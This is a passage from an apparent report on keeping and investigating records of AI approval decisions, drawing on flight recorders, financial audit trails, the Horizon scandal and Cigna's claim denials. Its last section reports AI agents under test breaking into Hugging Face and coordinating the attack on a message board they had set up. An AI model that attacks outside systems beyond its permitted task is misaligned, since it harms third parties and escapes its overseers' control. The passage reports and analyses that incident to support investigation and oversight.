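Voice recordings need special protection because pilots record themselves at work every day. Thirty-seven submissions on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions and individual pilots feared that employers might use the sound against them, that crews would speak less freely, and that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to an accident. American rules bar the FAA from using the recordings for fines or action against a pilot's licence, but the FAA has no control over what the airline does with the recorder once it gets it back. Under Annex 13, other authorities may release a recording only if they decide that the benefit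 outweighs the harm to future investigations.

Independence is just as important. South Korea's investigation board, for example, used to belong to the transport ministry, which was also responsible for airport safety. In August 2026 police asked prosecutors to indict seven ministry officials over what police say were false statements that the antenna structures met regulations. The board now answers to the prime minister's office, and its new chair has promised to strengthen its independence (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*).

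Final reports are generally due within a year, but countries publish them for only about half of the accidents covered by international rules, according to The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*.

The people around an AI approver may need protection from blame, though the approver itself doesn't. After the €48,000 payment, the company will want to hear from the clerk whose account was used to enter the new bank details, the people who wrote the policy and the engineer who built the harness. If the same company runs the approver, holds the log and writes the report, it is in much the same position as the Korean ministry.

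### Black boxes for robots and cars

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and autonomous systems. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. In a 2020 paper, they and several colleagues drafted a framework for robot accident investigations that covers the investigation process as well as the recorder. The process matters because recorders alone were not enough in the Korean investigation.

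Regulators have gone further with cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a data store that records a short list of events, such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time, and a reason where one applies.

This list works well for establishing whether the person or the system was driving, which is usually the first thing an insurer wants to know. Claude Code's log has a corresponding field that shows whether a model, a person or a fixed rule allowed an action. But the regulation doesn't require the store to keep the camera images the system used to judge the road. An investigator could learn that the system was steering when the car hit a parked lorry, but not whether it had detected the lorry. An approver's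 log has the same gap if it records the verdict but not the input.

### Measurements and open-ended text

Aircraft and AI approvers can record comparable amounts of data. Many flight data recorders take 1,024 values of 12 bits each second, or about 138 megabytes in 25 hours. A company with a thousand payment approvals a day would store about 80 megabytes of input daily at the size assumed earlier.

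Regulators can list in advance the parameters a flight recorder must capture because the physics of flight determines most of what can matter, and engineers can test each sensor against the quantity it measures. An AI approver's input is text that anyone may have written, including a fraudster, so its log can contain an exact copy of a false invoice.

The list of parameters that aircraft must record has also had gaps. When a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, its flight data didn't include the rudder's position. The NTSB took more than four years to conclude that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilot's command. The four extra parameters for 737s were added later. A company can find similar gaps in its decision records before a loss by checking their fields against its own policy.

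The comparison between flight recorders and approval logs is weakest for the approver's reasons. A pedal sensor measures what the pilot did without relying on the pilot's account. The cockpit voice recording comes closer to an approver's stated rationale because both consist of words. But pilots talk to each other in order to fly the aircraft, while an approver writes its rationale to go with the verdict. Investigators can also check the pilots' words against sensor measurements from the same second. In an approval log, the parts that work like measurements are those that something other than the approver can record.

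Investigators can rerun an approval made by an AI system, but they can only simulate the landing of flight 2216, and the simulation depends on the assumptions of the engineers who built it.

The armour around an aircraft's flight recorders protects them from fire and water but not from tampering by their owner. Investigators usually take charge of the recorders soon after a serious accident. An approval log, by contrast, may stay with the company whose conduct is in question for weeks before anyone outside asks for it, so it needs checkpoints more than physical protection.

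A few features of the aircraft system would still transfer well. The logging service could run on a separate machine, so that a harness crash doesn't end the record the way the power failure did at Muan. Saving the record shouldn't depend on people who are busy with the emergency. In the payment case, the software could automatically place a hold on the approval's record as soon as an employee marks a supplier's payment as missing.

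## Financial audit trails

A legal hold saves the record of the €48,000 payment, but an accountant would still have to trace the money, starting with the company's books. A bookkeeper enters Harlow Castings' invoice, number 2291, in the *journal*, a list of transactions in date order, and copies the entry to the *ledger*, which has an account for each supplier. The supplier accounts add up to one line in the annual accounts, the total owed to suppliers. Each entry includes the number of the entry or document it came from, so a reviewer can trace the total back to invoice 2291 or the invoice forward to the total.

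### Working backwards and forwards

Auditors follow an audit trail in two directions to find different errors. In *vouching*, they start from an entry in the books and look for the document behind it. In *tracing*, they start from a document and look for its entry.

Suppose the ledger lists 40 purchases in May and the warehouse has 41 delivery notes. Vouching all 40 entries turns up one with no delivery note, so the company may have recorded a purchase that never happened. Tracing all 41 notes turns up two with no ledger entry. Vouching can't find those two because it starts from ledger entries, and they have none. A company that wants to look more profitable is likely to invent sales and leave out costs, so an auditor who suspects this will vouch the sales and trace the costs.

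An audit of AI approvals also needs both tests, so the reconciliation described earlier compares the bank statement with the approval records in each direction. Accountants make omissions visible by numbering forms before anyone fills them in. If the delivery notes run from 501 to 541 and number 523 is missing, somebody has to explain the gap. The payment gateway could likewise number each request before the approver judges it, and a missing number would then reveal an omitted verdict.

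Neither test would have caught the Harlow Castings fraud. The payment had a genuine invoice, a matching order and an approval, and the ledger showed the supplier as paid. To catch this kind of fraud, accountants compare the ledger with the statement the supplier sends. Harlow Castings' statement would have shown invoice 2291 as unpaid.

### Separating approval from payment

Companies try not to let one person approve a payment, send it, record it and check the bank statement. Someone who approves and sends payments can pay themselves. Someone who sends and records them can take the money and book it as a purchase. If different people do these jobs, a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

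In the €48,000 case, one deception was enough, because everyone after user ap-07 relied on the account number in the supplier's file. Many companies therefore also have different people change suppliers' details and approve payments, and have a second person confirm each change.

Running a payments agent and an AI approver as separate programs does not by itself provide segregation of duties. If both run on the same model and read the same invoice, a forgery that fools the agent may well fool the approver. An agent that can edit the approver's policy file effectively approves its own payments, and so does an engineer who can change both programs' instructions without anyone else's consent. The company should check who holds the passwords and who can edit the prompts, as well as how many programs the payment passes through. Adding another AI check may not help much, because similar models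 tend to miss the same things.

### Write-once storage and its alternative

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep some records for three years and others for six, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. From 1997, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use a write-once format. This didn't suit their working systems, which are constantly updated, as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains.

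In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to its broker recordkeeping rule, and brokers had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*. Under the alternative, a broker may let staff change a record if the system can re-create the original and, according to Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022), the versions in between. The system must log every change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person who made it.

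Take the earlier example of an employee who changes the phone-call field from "None" to "13:40, confirmed".

| Storage | What an investigator finds later |
|---|---|
| Ordinary database | "13:40, confirmed" |
| Write-once storage | "None" |
| Audit-trail system | Both entries, with the time of the change and the employee's name |
| Hash chain with an outside checkpoint | Proof that the entry has changed, but not what it said before |

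The audit-trail system gives an investigator the most information, but only if the software records changes accurately and nobody can edit the history. The hash chain doesn't depend on either condition, but it can't restore the original record. A company can get both advantages by hash-chaining the change history and sending its checkpoints to an outside party.

Rule 17a-3 sets out which records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 governs how it keeps them. An approval record without the account number would be useless however well the broker stored it.

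### Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In the autumn of 2001 the energy company Enron was close to collapse, and the SEC had begun asking questions. On 12 October, a lawyer at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, reminded colleagues of the firm's document retention policy, under which staff kept the final audit papers and discarded the rest. Employees then shredded large quantities of Enron documents. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

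A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing the investigation in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time the firm had almost no business left. It ruled that the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The court added that managers may properly tell staff to follow a valid retention policy in ordinary circumstances.

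Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 802 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record to obstruct a federal investigation. It covers acts done in contemplation of an investigation, so a person can commit the crime before any subpoena arrives. It also requires auditors to keep their workpapers for five years, which SEC rules extend to seven.

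Deleting approval records on a fixed schedule isn't a crime under Section 802, because nobody intends to obstruct an investigation. But an executive who expects an investigation and shortens the schedule to delete the records before it begins could well be committing a crime.

### An auditor with no connection to the work

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of American listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the auditor's file to contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, along with the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

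Applied to the Harlow Castings approval, the test gives different results for the default Claude Code log and the fuller sample record:

| What the reader must be able to see | Default log entry | Sample record |
|---|---|---|
| The checks made | Nothing | Invoice against order and amount against mandate, on the approver's word |
| The evidence used | Nothing | The full input |
| The conclusion | "Allow" | "Approve", with no phone call |
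| Who did the work | A classifier, version unknown | A model, with its exact version |
| Who reviewed it, and when | Nothing | Nothing |

The sample record falls short only in its last row, because no one reviewed the approver's work before the money left. An audit partner reviews the work of junior staff, but a company that uses an AI approver to avoid interrupting people can't have a person check every verdict. It could have a person review a sample and record the reviewer and date for each case reviewed. The record should show that the other payments had no reviewer.

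The PCAOB also explains that an auditor can't rely on a checklist of completed and initialled steps without supporting documentation in the file. An "approve" without findings is much like those initials. The format described earlier, with a finding and a quoted passage for each criterion, comes closer to what the board expects.

Under the standard, an oral explanation can clarify what is in the file, but it isn't persuasive evidence by itself that the auditor did the work. The English courts took a similar view of reasons given late. Auditors have a deadline for completing the file, which the board has cut from 45 days to 14. After the deadline, they may add documents if they record the date, the author and the reason, but they may not remove any.

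A company could run the test on its own records by giving 20 approvals to an outside accountant, with no access to the staff or the software, and asking what the approver checked and on what evidence. If the accountant can answer for all 20, as many as 14% of the company's other approval records could still fail, at 95% confidence, so a larger sample would be better. Passing would show only that the records are understandable, and an understandable record can still document a mistake, as the sample record does.

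Requiring this much for every action would be excessive. Auditors do it for conclusions that investors rely on, and a company could likewise apply the test only to payments above a certain amount and changes that are hard to undo.

### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

The records in a single company's books share a numbering system, but regulators who investigate a stock market have to combine records from many firms that have no common system.

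On 6 May 2010 American share indices plunged and then recovered, temporarily wiping out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), by a commissioner at the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), summarises the cause that regulators found. In a nervous market with few buyers, one firm used a trading program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. The fall then spread as traders moved between markets to profit from price differences.

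The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the full report after 147 days, on 30 September. The Fiscal Times attributes the delay to regulators having to request data from the exchanges. That probably overstates the role of missing data, since the staff also spent the time interviewing market participants and analysing order books. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader the report hadn't mentioned, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to it.

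The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why the older records were hard to combine. To link one firm's record to another's, an investigator needs a field that identifies the order in both. If a broker's log has "order 77, sell 500 shares" and an exchange's log has "sell 500 shares, 14:42:03", the investigator can't confirm that they describe the same order.

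In 2012 the SEC required the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders across firms and exchanges. Each firm that handles an order reports its own number for the order and enough information to identify the previous step. The system links these reports into a chain with one identifier, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer's broker to its execution or cancellation. Once a payment leaves the company, its approval needs the same kind of link, which is another reason to put the approval's code in the bank transfer's reference line.

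The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. It covers shares and share options but not futures, so it still wouldn't record the sale of 75,000 futures contracts that regulators identified as the trigger.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but its 2025 budget was over $248 million. Higher volume explains most of the increase. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. On those figures, the cost per trillion records fell from an expected $3.8 million to about $1.6 million. A company that logs AI approvals could also underestimate volume, since agents can multiply the number of actions much faster than staff did.

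The audit trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million, after several cuts. In March, to save money, the SEC (2026) let the exchanges delete all data older than three years and stop reporting messages they had rejected. The second change removes the market's equivalent of an AI system's refusals from the trail.

The other complaint was about privacy. The system no longer collects customers' names, addresses or years of birth, but it still gives each customer an anonymous identifier. Regulators can follow one customer's trading across brokers but must ask the brokers for the customer's name. Approval records could identify clerks and suppliers in the same way.

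The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay for the system, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system and fund it with money from Congress. Firms would still report much the same data and would keep their own copies for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The proposal is open for comment. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that some conservatives had wanted to abolish the system, and that the SEC has used its data to prosecute an alleged $47 million trading fraud.

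### The Post Office and Horizon

In one of the worst recent failures involving accounting records, Britain's state-owned Post Office insisted that faulty records were right. The Post Office relies on *subpostmasters*, self-employed people who run its local branches. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in those branches. Horizon began to show shortfalls, meaning that the till held less cash than the accounts recorded. The Post Office made subpostmasters repay the difference and accused many of theft or false accounting.

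Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought cases against about 1,000 people, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. About 236 went to prison.

From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. It was hard for subpostmasters to produce such evidence because Fujitsu kept the list of known errors and the detailed audit data. In many cases, the Post Office prosecuted without obtaining that data.

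The Post Office had also long denied that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could add an entry that looked as though someone in the branch had made it. Until July 2015, the log of Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts recorded when people logged on and off but not what they changed, so the logs couldn't show who had done what.

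An entry can mislead even when nobody has interfered with it. At a branch in Yorkshire in 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment after a communications failure. The data that Post Office investigators normally used made it look as though the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. Only Fujitsu's detailed logs showed that the system had done it. Older Claude Code log entries had the same fault, since they made an approval by a model look like one by a fixed rule.

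Fujitsu protected the stored audit data with digital seals, a form of hash, and its witnesses cited them as proof of the data's integrity. The seals could show that nobody had altered a file after Fujitsu stored it. A false transaction that a bug or a support engineer had already put into the accounts would be sealed with the rest of the data.

Subpostmasters also had to accept the figures at the end of each accounting period to keep trading, and Horizon had no button for disputing them. The record then showed that the subpostmaster had agreed. An "accepted" entry isn't evidence of agreement if the person had no other option, and the same applies when a clerk can confirm an AI approver's verdict but can't question it.

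### What the courts and the inquiry found

The 2019 judgment came in a case against the Post Office by 555 subpostmasters, which settled for £58 million. The judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that the older version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew, and that prosecuting people on that basis was an affront to justice. Parliament cleared others by an Act in 2024. By the time of a committee report in 2026, 611 convictions had been quashed under the Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026).

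A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume in July 2025. Williams found that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Eastern Eye, *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*). He considered it a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of the affair. The volume covered the harm and the compensation, and left the question of blame for later.

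By the end of September 2026 the redress schemes had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants. In May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and held eight million documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police hope to send files to prosecutors in early 2028.

The government has also ordered an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One of those programs, Capture, may have caused false shortfalls as well. Members of Parliament fear that many of its victims will never receive compensation, because the records from that time are incomplete.

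## Medical records and their audit logs

Hospitals, like the Post Office, keep two kinds of records about the same events. The *clinical record*, or chart, holds what doctors and nurses found, what they did and why. The electronic record system also keeps an *audit log* of which user account opened, added or changed each item, and when. It logs when items are opened partly because hospitals use the log to catch staff who look up patients they aren't treating.

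In a hypothetical case, a patient with a severe headache has a brain scan and goes home. At 19:00 the patient returns with a bleed that was visible on the scan.

| Time | Chart | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | "Scan reviewed, no bleeding" | Dr Weber's account signs the note |
| 11:25 | "Told patient to return if headache worsens" | Nothing |
| 11:30 | Patient goes home | A nurse's account enters the discharge |
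| 19:10 | Nothing | Dr Weber's account opens the scan for the first time |
| 19:14 | Nothing | Dr Weber's account adds the 11:25 entry |

According to the chart alone, Weber checked the scan and warned the patient. The log suggests that Weber signed the note without opening the scan, and wrote the warning after the patient came back. Neither conclusion is certain. Weber may have looked at the scan on a colleague's screen, or in the radiology department's own viewer, which may keep a separate log. The log also identifies only the account, and someone else could have used a computer that Weber had left logged in.

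### Corrections that leave the original readable

Weber's entry is suspicious because of its date. Doctors often remember something after signing a note, and the accepted practice is to write an *addendum*, a signed addition that carries the time of writing. If the entry had read "19:14: at 11:25 I told the patient to return", a reader could have decided how much weight to give it. The equivalent on paper is to cross out a mistake with a single line, so that it stays legible, and to initial and date the correction.

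American law applies the same principle to patients' corrections. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets patients request amendments to their records. A hospital that accepts must identify the affected records and append or link to the amendment, according to the rule's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The hospital may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach and include when it later discloses the disputed information. Horizon gave subpostmasters no comparable way to dispute a figure.

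21 CFR Part 11 has a stricter rule for electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires from drug and device makers, such as manufacturing and clinical trial records. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes may not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. The clause has been in force since 1997. On the blog of ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineers, Buta calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements, because many teams think it is enough to log who changed what and when. A log could include all of that and still break the rule if an administrator can edit it or if it stores the new value without the old one.

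The FDA's 1997 requirement that audit trails be "computer-generated" offers less protection when the approver is an AI system. The FDA wanted the computer to record what a human operator did so that the operator couldn't write the record. When the operator is a program, its harness can write the record of the program's actions and still satisfy the wording.

HIPAA's rule for hospitals' systems is much looser. It requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" and a unique identifier for each user, according to the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, but it doesn't list what a log entry must contain. A mechanism for detecting improper changes to health records is only "addressable", so an organisation may use an alternative, or in some cases none, if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable. The duty to examine activity is more useful than the duty to record it, since many companies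 store logs that nobody reads until something goes wrong.

HIPAA also requires organisations to keep the documentation its security rules call for, such as policies and records of required assessments, for six years. The requirement doesn't name raw audit logs, so whether it covers them is debatable. State law usually determines how long a hospital must keep a patient's chart. A hospital could therefore still have the chart when the patient sues but no longer have the log needed to check it.

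The company in the €48,000 case can correct its records in the same way as a hospital. Approval 8841 keeps its verdict, "approve", and the investigator adds a new entry that refers to it. In that entry, the investigator records that the account belonged to a fraudster and that nobody phoned the supplier. The rules on erasing personal data described earlier still apply to both entries.

### Audit logs in malpractice cases

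Patients' lawyers ask for audit logs because they can show whether a doctor opened a test result before making a decision, and whether anyone added to the notes after a complaint. Hospitals often resist, arguing that the log isn't part of the medical record or that producing it is a burden.

In *Vargas v Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail for the period after a patient's operation, because it considered the trail likely to yield information about the patient's care during that period. The patient didn't first have to prove that anyone had falsified the chart. This matters for AI approvals too, because investigators can rarely find evidence of tampering without seeing the log.

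The log can also protect a doctor. If a patient claims that nobody looked at a blood test for six hours, an entry showing that the doctor opened it two minutes after it arrived is strong evidence against the claim. The entry doesn't show that the doctor understood the result. Similarly, an approver's stored input doesn't show that the approver understood it.

### Measuring doctors' work from the log

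Researchers use the same logs to find out how clinicians spend their time. A 2017 study by Brian Arndt and colleagues used three years of log data from 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. The doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the electronic record, including 1.4 hours after the clinic had closed. The researchers checked the log-based times against direct observation.

In 2020, Adam Rule, Michael Chiang and Michelle Hribar reviewed 85 studies based on medical record audit logs. Only 19 had validated their results in any way, 9 of them by direct observation, with varying accuracy.

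Validation matters because a log records when actions happened, and researchers have to work out from those times how long activities took. Suppose a doctor opens a chart at 10:00:00, opens the lab results at 10:00:40, starts a note at 10:06:40 and signs it at 10:08:00. The entries don't show whether the doctor spent the six minutes before starting the note reading the results or talking on the phone.

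| Rule for the long gap | Time the doctor appears to have worked |
|---|---|
| Count all of it | 8 minutes |
| Count at most 90 seconds | 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| Leave it out | 2 minutes |

Time estimates from the same log therefore differ by a factor of four, so a claim about how long somebody spent on a decision means little without the rule used to calculate it.

### Notes that look more thorough than the visit

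Electronic charts make it easy to write a long note quickly. A doctor can copy yesterday's note, import lab values, or insert a template that lists a normal finding for every part of the body.

In 2017 Michael Wang and colleagues traced the source of each piece of text in 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. On average, clinicians typed 18% of a note by hand and copied 46% from elsewhere, and the software imported the other 36%. In 2022 Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues reported on 104 million notes in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Half of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient, and the duplicated share rose from 33% for notes written in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

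Careful doctors also copy text, since a patient's 1998 operation belongs in every summary and retyping it would only introduce errors. Better evidence of carelessness comes from Carl Berdahl and colleagues (2019), who had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits and then compared the notes with what had happened. Audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the doctors had noted asking about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those they had noted examining. With nine trainees, the percentages may not hold elsewhere, and the observers may have missed quick examinations. Still, many entries described questions that weren't in the recordings, and nobody could have discovered this from the notes alone.

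An AI approver's rationales can have the same fault, and they also may not reflect the real cause of a verdict. If the approver writes "Invoice matches order. Amount is within the mandate." for thousands of payments, the repetition may mean only that the same grounds apply to each. The company can test this by comparing the rationales for payments to changed accounts with those for payments to unchanged ones. If they are indistinguishable, the rationales give a reader no information about the risk that the policy was written to catch.

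### Cigna's denials in 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about speed and signatures concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, with the Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The system checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If the claim matches the list, the system can approve it automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a *medical director*, a doctor employed by the insurer, who signs the denial.

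According to former employees, the doctors signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. ProPublica's article doesn't explain the calculation behind that average, so it's unclear whether it comes from timestamps and, if it does, how gaps between them were counted.

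One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed the patient's deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

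Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It called the description of its doctors denying claims without examining them "incorrect." It also said that reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to help determine whether services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without giving one of its own. It also argues that a doctor could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

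That argument has some force, because if the only question is whether a code appears on a list, a few seconds are enough and a doctor adds little. But the denial letters carried a doctor's signature and told patients that their treatment wasn't medically necessary. Most readers would take this to mean that a doctor had considered their case.

In March 2025 the judge let part of the lawsuit continue. According to Courthouse News, he rejected a reading of the insurance plan that required only that a medical director "pushes the button". At that stage he had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

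Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California treats their claims as never having gone through PxDx. That inference is sound only if PxDx never fails to create a letter, and the evidence for that came from Cigna.

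No court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Cigna's response is due on 11 January 2027 under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

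### Why speed means less for a model

If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, a doctor can't have read a patient's file in that time. At 250 words a minute, a person reads five words in 1.2 seconds.

The same reasoning doesn't work for an AI approver. In the sample record, the verdict on the Harlow Castings payment came 4.5 seconds after the request. A model can process thousands of words in that time, and the delay depends largely on the length of the input and output and on how busy the server is. A verdict after nine seconds could come from the same computation on a slower machine. An investigator therefore can't use a short delay as evidence that the approver ignored the new account, or a long one as evidence that it considered the account carefully.

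Extremely short times are still informative. If the log shows a verdict three milliseconds after the request, the harness probably never called a hosted model, and may have applied a fixed rule or reused an earlier answer. Timing also remains good evidence about people. For example, it can reveal a clerk who confirms the approver's verdicts as fast as one former Cigna doctor described signing denials, 50 in ten seconds.

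### A signature from someone who can answer questions

A signed medical entry belongs to a named person. A lawyer can question the doctor under oath about what they looked at, and a licensing board can discipline them, neither of which is possible with an AI approver. In the Cigna case, the patients' lawyers had questioned several of the company's witnesses by August 2026.

A company can still make named people responsible for the approver. Part 11 requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. For the payment approver, the finance director could sign each version of the payments policy, and an engineer could sign each change of model or prompt. An investigator could then ask the director why the software approved a payment without a logged phone call, and ask the engineer how they had tested the new version. Neither could tell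 the investigator how the changed account affected the model's decision.

The record should describe these signatures accurately. If the finance director never sees the thousand payments approved each day, their records should say "Responsible for the approver: finance director", not "Approved by: finance director".

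## Investigating failures of AI systems from their logs

An AI approver can't testify, so an investigator works mainly from records. Other companies hold several of these records, which won't last, so an investigation starts with the ones that will be lost first.

### The €48,000 payment, step by step

Harlow Castings asks for its money 14 days after the payment. That day, the investigator places legal holds on the records, copies them and hashes the copies. The investigator also requests records from the bank, the telephone provider and the auditor who holds the checkpoints. If the approver runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI may keep its own copy of the request sent to the model for up to 30 days, so at most 16 days remain to obtain it. Until the inquiry ends, a person reviews every payment to a recently changed account, because the AI approver is still running.

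**Establishing a timeline.** The accounting system shows the change of bank details at 09:12 local time, while the gateway uses UTC. If the company is in Germany, the change was made at 07:12 UTC, almost seven hours before the approval. The two-hour difference doesn't affect the order of events here. But if the system had shown 15:12, an investigator who read that as UTC would have placed the change after the approval, although it was made about 50 minutes before.

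To identify the versions in use at 14:03, the investigator needs the model name that the provider returned, the text of policy version 14, the harness version and the deployment identifier. The provider's changelog for the following two weeks shows whether a rerun would happen under the same conditions.

**Investigators should compare independent records.** Suppose the bank's statement shows the same account number as the approval record, and the hash chain matches the auditor's checkpoint. The telephone provider lists no call from the company to Harlow Castings that day. The company has no logging proxy, so only the harness recorded the approver's input, but the model provider's token count closely matches that copy.

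**Rerun.** The reruns described earlier passed the payment 83 times in 100, and 97 times without the notice of the new account.

**State what stays undecidable.** The investigator can then give each statement its own standing:

| Statement | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The approver passed a payment to the fraudster's account | Established | Matching hashes, bank statement |
| The approver had the new account and the phone-call rule in its input | Probable | The harness's copy, the provider's token count |
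| Nobody phoned the supplier | Probable | "None" in the record and no call on the company's lines, though someone could have used a private phone |
| The approver usually passes this payment | Established for the rerun conditions | 83 of 100 reruns |
| ap-07 personally entered the new details | Undecidable | The change history identifies only the account |
| Why the model returned "approve" that day | Undecidable | No surviving record could settle it |

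The company paid without the phone call its policy required. The approver probably had everything it needed to refuse, and no other component checked for the call. The missing check is the most useful finding for preventing a repeat, because a fixed rule in the gateway would have stopped the payment whatever the model answered. The investigator shouldn't write that the model "ignored" the new account, since the reruns suggest that the notice affected its answers somewhat.

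### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

No approver was in place, so this was not an approval failure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests ran without the auto-review that it offers to Codex users. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the recorded sessions, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and the result can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal.

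The case matters here because three groups tried to reconstruct the same events from different records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, according to its own account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had its system logs and its records of training and testing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published their results separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on two sets of data:

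- About 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had set up on an internal server. Most entries were fragments of files, and they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning of one agent.

Around 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The two companies connected their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account.

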